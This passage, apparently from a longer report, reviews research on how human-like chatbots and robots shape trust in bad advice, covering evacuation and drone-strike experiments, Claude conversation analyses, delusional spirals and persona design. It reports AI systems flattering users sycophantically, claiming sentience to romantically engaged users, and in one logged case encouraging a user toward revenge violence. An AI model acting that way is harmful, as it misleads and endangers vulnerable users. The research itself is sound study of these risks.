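In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) studied a situation close to Ana and Ben's. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and sent it to the assistant, which gave a false answer in a style that was more conversational for some participants than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Participants then rated how credible they found the assistant and its answer.

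People who got the more conversational answers were more likely to believe them, even when the claims were blatantly wrong (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

The researchers attribute the effect to the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines can't make subjective judgements. A conversational style weakened this belief, which led to more trust. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, Liao and Sundar instead emphasised social presence, the feeling of being in someone's company. Someone who stops believing that the assistant is incapable of judgement sees more agency in it, but a feeling of company could raise trust without any belief about whether the assistant can think. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

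The experiment also measured belief rather than compliance. Someone who moves from "certainly false" to "probably false" about ginger will still have chemotherapy. The same small change could matter more for a plausible claim, such as the one about Ben's tablets.

### Who checks the answer

The same experiment tested whether giving people a way to check the answer would protect them. There were four versions of the assistant:

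- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants had to click to check the answer before going on
- a button that they could click if they wanted to

The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

Where checking was optional, this comparison could exaggerate the benefit, because the people who clicked may already have been sceptical. Suppose half the people given the optional button doubt the claim and rate its credibility at 3 out of 7, while the other half believe it and rate it at 5. If only the doubters click, and checking changes nobody's mind, those who clicked will average 3 and those who didn't will average 5, so the button will seem to have lowered credibility by 2 points.

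A fair test compares everyone who had the optional button with everyone who had no way to check. In the example, both groups would average 4, which correctly shows no effect. The compulsory button also avoids the problem because believers have to click too. Results from that version are therefore better evidence that checking itself makes people more sceptical.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (*The Decision to Verify*, 2026) provide evidence that people who check a chatbot's answers differ from people who don't. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each question, three right and three wrong. Participants could open a web search with one click, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

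Eighty-two of the 199 people checked ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 checked them for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no reliable difference to whether they checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but they reported their trust after the task, so what they found while checking may have affected it. If the same is true of health questions, an optional button will mostly help people who already have doubts, and Ben would probably not click it.

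Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's style. Half the participants got neutral answers, and the other half got the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often (p = 0.03). The estimate implies that someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one (95% confidence interval about 52% to 80%).

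There are two reasons for caution. First, the analysis adjusts for participants' confidence and for how difficult they thought the question was for the chatbot, but they rated both after answering, so the warm style may have affected these ratings too. Second, participants with the warm chatbot did not get significantly fewer answers right when it was wrong (p = 0.35). Each question had three wrong options, so some of the people it misled might otherwise have chosen another wrong answer.

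The warm style increased agreement with correct answers by a similar amount, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may make people more accepting of advice in general rather than worse at telling good advice from bad. If so, whether warmth helps or harms users would depend on how often the chatbot is wrong.

### Following a robot towards a fire

Research on people following machines into physical danger goes back at least to a staged fire described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). In the experiment, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. With some of them, the robot went into the wrong room and travelled in circles on the way. With several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the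 corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through.

All of the volunteers followed the robot, however badly it had performed before. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. They varied how reliable it had been but not how human it looked, so the experiment can't show whether a more human-like robot would be harder to disobey.

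A study from the University of California, Merced, published in late 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior*, made that comparison. The researchers put about 300 students in a virtual-reality copy of their laboratory and nearby buildings, where a robot showed them around. The robot went the wrong way twice and admitted its mistakes, according to the Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026). Then a fire or a shooting began. In the fire, participants smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt the warmth of a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot told them there was an emergency and asked them to follow.

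Fifty-nine per cent of participants followed the robot's instructions past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire. The figure was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for a plain one. When the robot shut down instead of giving instructions, everyone escaped or hid straight away.

If the two robots had equal groups of about 150 people, the standard error of the 20-point gap would be:

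√(0.69 × 0.31 / 150 + 0.49 × 0.51 / 150) ≈ 0.056

The 95% confidence interval would then be about 9 to 31 points. Equal groups are plausible, because 59% is halfway between 49% and 69%. But the 300 students may include those whose robot shut down. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, an earlier paper by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes the method with three groups, one for each robot and one for the shutdown. With about 100 people per group, the interval would be 7 to 33 points. The humanoid shape probably made people more likely to follow, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

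It is also unclear which belief was responsible. Participants who felt more positively about robots were more likely to follow the robot, which suggests liking played a part. A humanoid may also look better suited to guiding people through a building, or be more familiar as something to follow. The researchers think extreme stress narrows people's attention and makes them want to stick together, and that this becomes dangerous when they treat a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion. This explanation involves perceived intent as much as perceived agency.

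People in virtual reality know that they can't burn to death, so they may follow a robot out of curiosity or because they think the experiment requires it. The shooting scenario described by Holbrook and colleagues included precautions against this. Participants first spent two minutes exploring a building freely, and the robot told them that they could leave through any visible exit. During the shooting, they also saw other characters escape through nearby exits. Everyone fled or hid when the robot shut down, which suggests that they took the emergency seriously. Even so, some may have kept following the robot out of habit, because it had guided them for most of the session.

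*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* gives some support for using virtual reality. It compared virtual and physical versions of the same robot-guided evacuation and found that people's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were similar in both. But people in a staged physical fire may also assume that the researchers will keep them safe, so both versions could overstate what would happen in a real fire.

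The high rate at which people followed the guide robot after two navigation errors seems to conflict with the experiment in which Pepper lost more than half of its influence after making mistakes. Time pressure may explain the difference. Participants who argued with Pepper about a desert island had time to form their own opinion, while those in the fire experiment had to act at once. Georgia Tech Research Institute notes that in simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The guide robot also admitted its mistakes, whereas Pepper defended its choices with bad arguments, which may have made people more suspicious.

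### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied advice that could harm other people. Participants in a simulation decided whether an armed drone should fire a missile. They first saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike.

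The robot's answers were random. It disagreed with participants in half of the 12 rounds, regardless of whether they were right. It also introduced itself as fallible and told them the final decision was theirs.

In the first experiment, 135 students changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8% of the time, little better than chance.

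About half of these students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot and the rest with a projection of it. They rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86 out of 5), but it had no more influence on their decisions. The ratings differed by only about a third of a standard deviation, and each group had fewer than 70 people, so the experiment would probably have missed the small increase in compliance that such a difference might cause.

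The second experiment, with 423 US adults online, compared three robots. Participants changed their identification after disagreement in:

- 67.9% of cases with an animated humanoid that spoke, gestured and reacted to their choices
- 68.9% of cases with a machine that had cameras but no human shape, and spoke and reacted in the same way
- 65.1% of cases with the same machine when it explained the task aloud but then gave its answers only in a text box

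Holbrook and colleagues conclude that the two more interactive robots had modestly more influence, but the percentages alone are weaker evidence for this. Each robot disagreed with participants more than 800 times in total. Even if all those decisions were independent, the 2.8-point difference between the humanoid and the text-box machine would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The researchers did find a significant difference using a statistical model, but that model also included how often people changed their answers after the robot agreed with them, which they rarely did. A human shape seems to have added nothing to the effect of speech, since the talking machine had slightly more influence than the humanoid.

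The three designs also hardly changed how intelligent the robots seemed. Average ratings were 4.00 for the humanoid, 4.17 for the talking machine and 3.97 for the text-box machine, and no two differed reliably. The article reports that participants who rated their robot as more intelligent changed their decisions more often, but the strength of this link is hard to judge because some signs in the statistical results don't match the description in the text.

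The researchers interpret the link as evidence that people changed their minds because the robot seemed competent, and not only because they were deferring to authority. This is plausible, since participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who thought the robot was better than they were at the task were also more likely to change their decisions. But participants gave all these ratings after the task, so following the robot may have raised their ratings of it.

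Participants were less willing to change their answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse, so they resisted advice that would lead to a killing somewhat more than advice that would prevent one. The researchers had told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so sparing a target was not simply the safer choice. A chatbot user may likewise be more wary of a suggestion to attack someone than of a suggestion to ignore a serious symptom, even if both could end in a death.

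In the second experiment, people who changed their answers had also been less confident in them, at about 50%, compared with 67% for people who kept theirs. An unsure user like Ben may change his mind just because he thinks the chatbot knows more about blood pressure than he does.

### Dishonest and immoral advice

The robot experiments compared machines with different designs, while research on immoral advice mostly tests whether it matters that people know the advice comes from an AI.

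*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,572 people read advice encouraging either honesty or dishonesty, then did a task in which they could lie to earn more money. Some of the advice was written by an early language model and some by humans. Dishonest advice from the AI made people behave more dishonestly, even when they knew an AI had written it, and its effect was as strong as that of dishonest advice from humans.

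If people followed harmful advice mainly to share the blame with an adviser who has agency, the human advice should have been more corrupting than the program's. The advice may instead have given people an excuse for something that already tempted them, which could work whether it came from a person or a program.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's moral advice affected people's judgement even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Participants also underestimated its influence on them. The advice was inconsistent, so it could push people in opposite directions on the same moral question. The researchers conclude that telling users about the source is not enough to protect them.

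But people do not accept all such advice. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT influenced decisions about as much as an expert did. However, it had no effect when it advised people to take a small reward immediately, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly hard to influence. People who were more afraid of making a wrong decision were more easily influenced by both ChatGPT and the expert, and this was unrelated to their trust in AI. Their susceptibility may therefore have had little to do with how they saw the chatbot.

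Labels also made little difference to the influence of false information. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading article written by an AI affected people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Warning people in advance about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

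None of these results shows that perceived agency is irrelevant. A label tells people that the source is an AI, but they may still believe that the AI can reason. Ben and Ana both know that they are talking to a chatbot. The results do suggest that harmful advice keeps much of its influence even when people are told that it comes from an AI. To test the effect of a machine-like style, researchers would need to give people the same immoral advice in different styles, such as a sympathetic message from a named assistant and a short line of text from a program.

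### Advice that tells users they are right

Sycophantic chatbots, which agree with users too readily, can do harm without persuading them of anything new. A user who has treated someone badly may go to a chatbot for advice and leave more convinced that the other person was at fault.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in a live chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants who talked to a sycophantic AI rated themselves as more in the right than those who talked to a less sycophantic one, by 1.06 points (95% confidence interval about 0.8 to 1.3). They also said they were less likely to try to repair the relationship, by 0.51 points (about 0.25 to 0.8). Yet they rated the sycophantic AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

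These estimates adjust for participants' attitudes to AI, demographics, personality and experience with AI. People with more positive attitudes to AI trusted the chatbot more but did not feel more in the right, so general enthusiasm about AI can't explain why people felt more justified. But the estimate for attitudes averages over both versions of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether enthusiasts were more susceptible to flattery.

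This analysis compares chatbots by how much they agreed with users, not by their labels or styles. A machine-like style might weaken the effect if people value agreement because someone seems to understand them. It might also strengthen the effect, because a program's verdict can seem impartial. Ana might dismiss "I completely understand why you did that" as empty politeness but take "your response was proportionate" as an objective assessment.

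### How many people follow the plain machine

Two of the robot experiments let readers compare the effect of a human-like design with the effect of getting advice from a machine at all. The table's "no contrary advice" column shows what people did when the robot shut down in the emergency or agreed with their first answer in the drone simulation.

| Behaviour | No contrary advice | Plain machine | Humanoid |
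|---|---|---|---|
| Went towards danger (UC Merced) | 0% | 49% | 69% |
| Changed identification (Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment) | 2% | 65% | 68% |

The plain robot had most of the humanoid's influence in both cases. In the emergency, it had about 71% (49/69) of the humanoid's effect. In the drone simulation, the figure was about 95% (63/66), after subtracting the 2% who changed their answers even when the robot agreed.

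If 1,000 people had to escape from a building with one of these robots and behaved as the students did, replacing the humanoid with the plain robot would keep about 200 of them from walking towards danger. But 490 would still do so, so changing the design would leave most of the problem unsolved.

But even the plain machines had some human-like cues. The plain robot in the emergency could speak, and the text-box machine explained the drone task aloud. Participants also rated the text-box machine's intelligence at 3.97 out of 5, so they may have followed it partly because they saw some agency in it. A machine that showed only an arrow or a number might have less influence.

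Liao and Sundar's experiment doesn't allow the same calculation for a chatbot, because every participant received a false answer from the assistant. Researchers could add a group that rates the same claims, such as the one about ginger and chemotherapy, without seeing a chatbot's answer. They could then see how much of the belief in false health advice comes from the conversational style, and how much would remain if a chatbot stated the claim as flatly as possible.

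## What real conversations show about who is at risk

Most of the experiments so far lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, and the participants were usually paid strangers, whereas Ben may talk to his chatbot for a year. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental harm linked to chatbots. The median length of use, where reported, was 12 months. By then a user may have received hundreds of suggestions and stopped asking anyone else for advice.

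Researchers can't reproduce real conversations in a laboratory, so they study conversation logs, surveys of regular users and reports of harm. But nobody randomly assigned these users to see more or less mind in the chatbot, so any link between that perception and harm could have another cause.

### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer site Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. It comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions. To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. One model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks. A stronger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe" and wrote short descriptions of them. Software then grouped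 similar descriptions, and the researchers worked from summaries of the groups.

They were looking for what they call disempowerment, which can take three forms:

- Reality distortion: the user comes to believe something false, for example because the chatbot confirms that colleagues are spying on them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user adopts moral judgements that don't fit their own values, for example by letting the chatbot decide whether a partner is "toxic".
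- Action distortion: the user acts against their own values, for example by sending a break-up message that the chatbot wrote.

A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each form. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe potential for each of the other two forms appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

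Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form, compared with about 5% of those about health and wellness and less than 1% of those about software development.

The exact rates are uncertain because a few errors can greatly change the measured rate of something rare. If only 30 in every 100,000 conversations really had severe potential for reality distortion, a model that found all 30 but wrongly flagged 46 others would produce the published rate of 0.076%. It would be right about more than 99.9% of conversations, yet most of its flags would be wrong. The researchers found that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this test counts a "moderate" rating and a "severe" one as agreement. They warn against treating their figures as precise.

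### Users who treat the chatbot as an authority

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely. One is authority projection, which means treating the chatbot as an authority whose judgement outranks one's own. In a mild case, a user writes "you're the expert on this", and in a severe one, a user promises to submit completely to the chatbot's wisdom. The other three are emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot for daily life, and vulnerability, such as being in a mental health crisis.

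Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300 conversations, and authority projection was much rarer. The researchers had 539 conversations with authority projection to sort by the role users gave Claude, compared with 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability. The most common role was an expert, mentor or adviser, but some users addressed Claude as their master, a god, a parent or a husband.

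All four factors were associated with more potential for disempowerment and with more signs that it had actually happened. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest associations with those signs. This is some of the closest evidence from real use that people who defer to a chatbot, or feel close to it, are more likely to act on what it tells them.

The association partly reflects how the conversations were rated, though. A user who writes "I only trust your ethical guidance" is both handing over a moral judgement and treating the chatbot as an authority, so one sentence can raise both scores. Attached users may also be more likely to come back and tell the chatbot what they did. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to a chatbot isn't harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors.

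About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief and, often, had acted on it. Some of these users believed that the AI was conscious and that its maker was abusing it. Some ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or moved house. Most showed no regret and still held the belief. In about 270 other conversations (0.018%), users had acted on the chatbot's words in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it, and some told the chatbot, "It wasn't me."

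The true numbers are probably higher, because most people who act on a suggestion have no reason to report back. The researchers found no confirmed cases of value judgement distortion, but someone who has adopted a chatbot's moral views may never notice.

### What a transcript can show about belief

People don't always believe what they type. Some users who called Claude "Master" were role-playing, and in some coding conversations "my master" appeared in code comments. The model also flagged conversations in which the user was the master and Claude the servant. In one group of romantic conversations, though, over half of the users described the relationship as real and not as role-play. Even they may have meant it in the half-serious way that Shevlin calls ironic.

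A belief that lasts for months and changes what someone does is probably sincere, and longer chat logs can show this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. One of them began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

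All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, but this is weaker evidence than it looks for the idea that seeing a mind in a chatbot contributes to harm. The average user's log contained more than 20,000 messages, one was enough to count, and a language model labelled them. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, and treating the chatbot as sentient was one of those signs. When they summarised the main themes of each log themselves, AI sentience was a theme in only nine of the 19. They had no comparison group, so it is unclear how often unharmed users write similar things.

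Transcripts are even less informative about someone like Ana. She might ask about her tablets, type "ok, thanks" and stop taking them. Her messages would not suggest authority projection or show that she had stopped. Transcript studies will therefore find more of the harm associated with devotion to a chatbot than of the harm associated with ordinary trust in a machine.

### How agreement can strengthen a false belief

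In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain how months of conversation with a chatbot could lead to delusion. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

In their account, the process starts when a user mentions a suspicion, for example that the neighbours are watching him. The chatbot tends to agree, partly because its developers trained it on people's ratings, and people rate agreement highly. The user becomes more confident and says so. The chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation, so its next answer fits the stronger belief. The user's belief that the chatbot is a friend can grow in the same way, and he may then see less of the people who could have corrected him.

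An invented calculation shows how quickly this could work. Suppose the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the neighbours are watching him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, so each time it agrees, he doubles the odds. After five independent-seeming agreements, the odds are:

1/9 × 2⁵ = 32/9 ≈ 3.6

This is a probability of about 78%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whatever the truth was, its agreement was not evidence, and he should have stayed at 10%.

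He mistook the chatbot's agreement for an independent opinion. Ana could make the same mistake as easily as Ben if she thinks a machine has no reason to flatter her. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that as chatbots become more common, they may influence most people less through companionship than by seeming impartial and well informed.

Their main test of the theory was a set of 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played a chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. However, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to take on one of six personas, some of which encouraged paranoia. The simulation shows that this feedback loop can occur between two language models, but not how often it occurs with people.

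In real chat logs, Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply that it was sentient within the next three messages. This suggests a possible feedback loop, in which a user who starts to see the chatbot as a partner gets replies that confirm that view.

Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people easier to mislead. They cite the country experiment, where only perceived intelligence was associated with taking more advice.

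The theory also assumes that the people at greatest risk already have fragile beliefs, meaning beliefs that change too easily or lose touch with reality. But people without fragile beliefs may also be at risk. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become convinced of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot could still, for instance, mention only the facts that support what the user already thinks.

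Reports of harm suggest that delusions often, but not always, involve seeing a mind in the chatbot. Clinicians found descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. The most common theme, found in 47 of the 102, was that the AI was conscious. Other themes included religion and supposed scientific discoveries. The true share could be higher, because people may have left things out of a short report. But the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had said that the AI was conscious, alive or real, which probably made this theme come up more often than others.

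### Companion users who report benefits

Many people who see a mind in a chatbot say it does them good. In *Chatbots as social companions*, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular users of Replika and 135 non-users in early 2023. On average, users thought their chatbot had helped their social life, their relationships with family and friends, and especially their self-esteem. None called it very harmful to any of these. One user said it had probably prevented their suicide twice.

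Users who saw more of a mind in the chatbot reported more benefit. Reported benefit correlated with perceived agency (0.32), experience (0.43) and consciousness (0.44), and most strongly with how human-like the chatbot seemed (0.52).

One objection is that Guingrich and Graziano recruited users through a Replika forum on Reddit. People who felt worse after using the app had probably stopped using it and left the forum. Those who stayed also had a reason to defend a relationship that others look down on. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was self-selecting and that they relied on self-reports.

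Non-users' answers raise another doubt. They only imagined having a Replika, yet those who saw more agency in it also expected more benefit, with the same correlation of 0.32. Since none of them had benefited from using it, the pattern may just reflect how favourably people view chatbots in general.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano then randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or social health compared with the games. Replika users who anthropomorphized it more said it had been better for their relationships. But they did not score higher on a separate questionnaire about their social health, so anthropomorphizing the chatbot may have affected how people judged its influence more than it affected their social lives.

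The experiment is also somewhat reassuring about dependence. Four weeks after it ended, only 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using the app, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the games. But these people had not sought out a companion, and the minority who download one and use it for years could react differently. That minority already tends to see more consciousness in ChatGPT than other people do.

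Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot has misled them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude conversations with user ratings, Sharma and colleagues found that users who seemed to have adopted a false belief were more likely than average to rate the conversation positively. People who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. Replika users may be right about their own lives, but their approval can't rule out harm.

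### Two cases that reached the courts

In 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Sewell had talked repeatedly to a chatbot called Dany. A CBS News headline about the lawsuit quoted the words "addictive and manipulative". A product can be both even if its user doesn't believe it is conscious, so such a complaint doesn't establish that Sewell thought Dany was.

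*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that Sewell's death is hard to explain unless he at least implicitly believed the chatbot was conscious. This is an inference from his actions, and the case doesn't settle what he believed. People can become strongly attached to a character they know is fictional, and a teenager in distress may have many reasons for despair.

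The other case involves a harmful suggestion more directly. BBC News reported in 2023 on a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and whose Replika chatbot encouraged him. He had wanted to do this before he started using the chatbot, as Guingrich and Graziano note, so he might have tried without it. The phrase "emotional relationship", which Dohnány and colleagues quote from the BBC's report, suggests attachment, but it doesn't show whether he thought the chatbot could reason, had aims of its own or was simply on his side.

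In his messages, one user in Moore and colleagues' study said he wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards. Seeing a mind in the chatbot made its suggestions persuasive to him and also gave him the motive for violence.

### Who is at higher risk

Researchers can only show that a group is at higher risk by comparing it with other users, and few studies have done this. The best evidence is about how people use a chatbot rather than who they are. In the Claude conversations, signs that the chatbot had distorted a user's beliefs or actions were more common among people who deferred to it, were attached to it, depended on it or were in distress, and among those asking about relationships or health. These findings are correlational and depend on a language model's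 ratings.

People with mental illness are probably at higher risk, but the evidence is indirect. Among the people who reported harm to themselves in Morrin and colleagues' data, 55% mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. It is impossible to say whether this is high without knowing how many similar users had a diagnosis and came to no harm. The concern is strongest for people with psychosis, who tend to become confident on little evidence, though the research showing this did not involve chatbots. A warning aimed only at people with a diagnosis would miss many others, because in 45% of all the reports, the harm appeared to be the person's first episode of a mental illness.

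It is uncertain whether loneliness puts users at greater risk. Isolation came up in 57% of the reports, but the form for relatives asked about it as something that happened after the person started using the chatbot. In the Replika experiment, people who were lonelier at the start did not anthropomorphize the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.03). A more vulnerable group, identified by loneliness, mental health, self-esteem and similar measures, also did not report a larger effect on their relationships. That comparison involved only 31 vulnerable people and 47 others, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it did not measure whether anyone followed harmful advice. The case for reminding isolated users that a chatbot is a program therefore rests more on the plausible assumption that they are easier to mislead than on evidence.

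Several other groups are only presumed to be at higher risk. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that autistic people may anthropomorphize more, and that people with social anxiety or insecure relationships may prefer a companion that never rejects them. Neither suggestion shows that these people follow more bad advice. Teenagers are the subject of some of the best-known lawsuits, but only 13 of the 185 reports concerned someone under 18, and the median age was 35. This doesn't show that teenagers are safer, because they may be less likely to fill in such a form. But the reports suggest that age limits alone would leave out most of the people who have reported harm so far.

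## Choosing a chatbot's persona

Designers choose a chatbot's persona, which includes what it calls itself and how it talks, though they can't choose whether a user is lonely, ill or in distress. Each of these design choices may affect a different belief that users hold about the chatbot.

Most human-like cues are the same whether the advice is good or bad. If a friendly name makes Ben more willing to follow the chatbot's advice, it will do so even when the advice about his tablets is wrong. Designers should therefore ask whether a cue helps users tell good advice from bad, as well as whether it raises trust.

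### Name and voice

A name probably matters little in a short text chat. In Google's six-country experiment, a human-like style that included a name made the chatbot seem more like a person, but it didn't make it seem more intelligent or lead people to entrust it with more money. A name like "Dr Alex" is different because it also implies that the chatbot is competent.

The evidence on voices is weaker. *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (University of Kansas, October 2026) describes a survey of 277 users of AI voice assistants. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and people who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to give it up. Human-likeness was linked to perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, and the link was stronger among people who felt more comfortable. Andrew Chen, who led the work,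 thinks people who feel at ease with a system stop examining the technology behind it.

This may be right, but a survey can't establish it, because people who rarely worry about security may enjoy voice assistants more in the first place. Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, surveyed users of conversational AI four times, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. In each wave, people who saw the AI as more of a social actor tended to enjoy it more and think it more intelligent, which in turn went with finding it more credible. But the same chain did not appear within individuals over time, as it should have if seeing the AI differently later changed how credible they found it. Whether people mainly typed or spoke to the AI had no such indirect link with credibility either.

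A chatbot's voice can affect how competent it seems, because listeners apply stereotypes to it. In DeAndrea's *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine* (2026), assistants that people perceived as very feminine were most credible on stereotypically feminine tasks and least credible on stereotypically masculine ones. The task made no difference to the credibility of assistants perceived as masculine. A voice can therefore change how credible advice seems, regardless of the advice's quality. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) reports that similar-sounding AI voices increase persuasion. None of this research tested whether people follow harmful advice, so a designer who needs a voice has good reason to test several.

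### First-person speech

The word "I" is often just a short, clear way to state a limit of the system, as in "I can't see your blood pressure readings." "I've thought carefully about your situation" describes a mental act, which encourages the user to see agency in the chatbot. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists pronouns, verbs such as "I think" and emotional phrases such as "I feel" as separate cues. A designer can keep the pronouns and drop the other two.

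There is only weak evidence about how saying "I" or using verbs of thinking affects compliance. The customer-service chatbot that said "I" gained trust, but it also paused before replying, so either cue could have been responsible. In the country experiment, people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice. That is a reason to expect verbs of thinking to matter more than the pronoun, but the finding was a correlation, and the experiment did not vary the wording.

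Verbs of thinking can also be unwarranted, since a chatbot can say it has "considered" a case after overlooking half of it. Giving its reasons is more useful, for example "because you are over 65 and have had a stroke", since the user can then notice if one of them is wrong.

### Claims to feel or to want something

A chatbot that says "I was worried about you" is claiming to have feelings. Such claims probably do little to make users follow factual advice, and might even make them less likely to follow it. People who saw more feeling in ChatGPT switched to its answers less often, and when Kadambi and colleagues made a chatbot appear to share users' feelings, trust did not reliably rise. The effect could differ for advice about grief or a marriage, where people may want an adviser who cares.

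The better reason for a chatbot not to claim feelings comes from long-term use. Some users whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied developed false beliefs over months, centered on a chatbot that seemed to love them. These cases can't show how often claiming feelings does harm, but a health or banking assistant loses almost nothing by never doing it.

Claims to have wishes or plans, such as "I want us to talk every night", mainly concern perceived intent, but users may not distinguish wanting from feeling. Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, analysed ratings of text-based chatbots by 373 people. Ratings of the capacities to feel and desire formed a single group, while ratings of the capacities to choose and think each formed their own. A chatbot that says it wants something may therefore seem more capable of feeling without seeming better at reasoning. Smit measured competence,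 warmth and morality separately from these capacities, so designers could use the scales to find out which belief about the chatbot a line in its persona has changed.

A chatbot's stated wishes are likely to be more persuasive when they are kind. In the 2023 experiment with a mental-health chatbot, people who read that it cared about users rated its advice as more effective. These ratings are moderate evidence at best, but they suggest that "I only want what's best for you", which a chatbot can say whether its advice is good or bad, could make a bad suggestion more persuasive.

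### Displays of confidence

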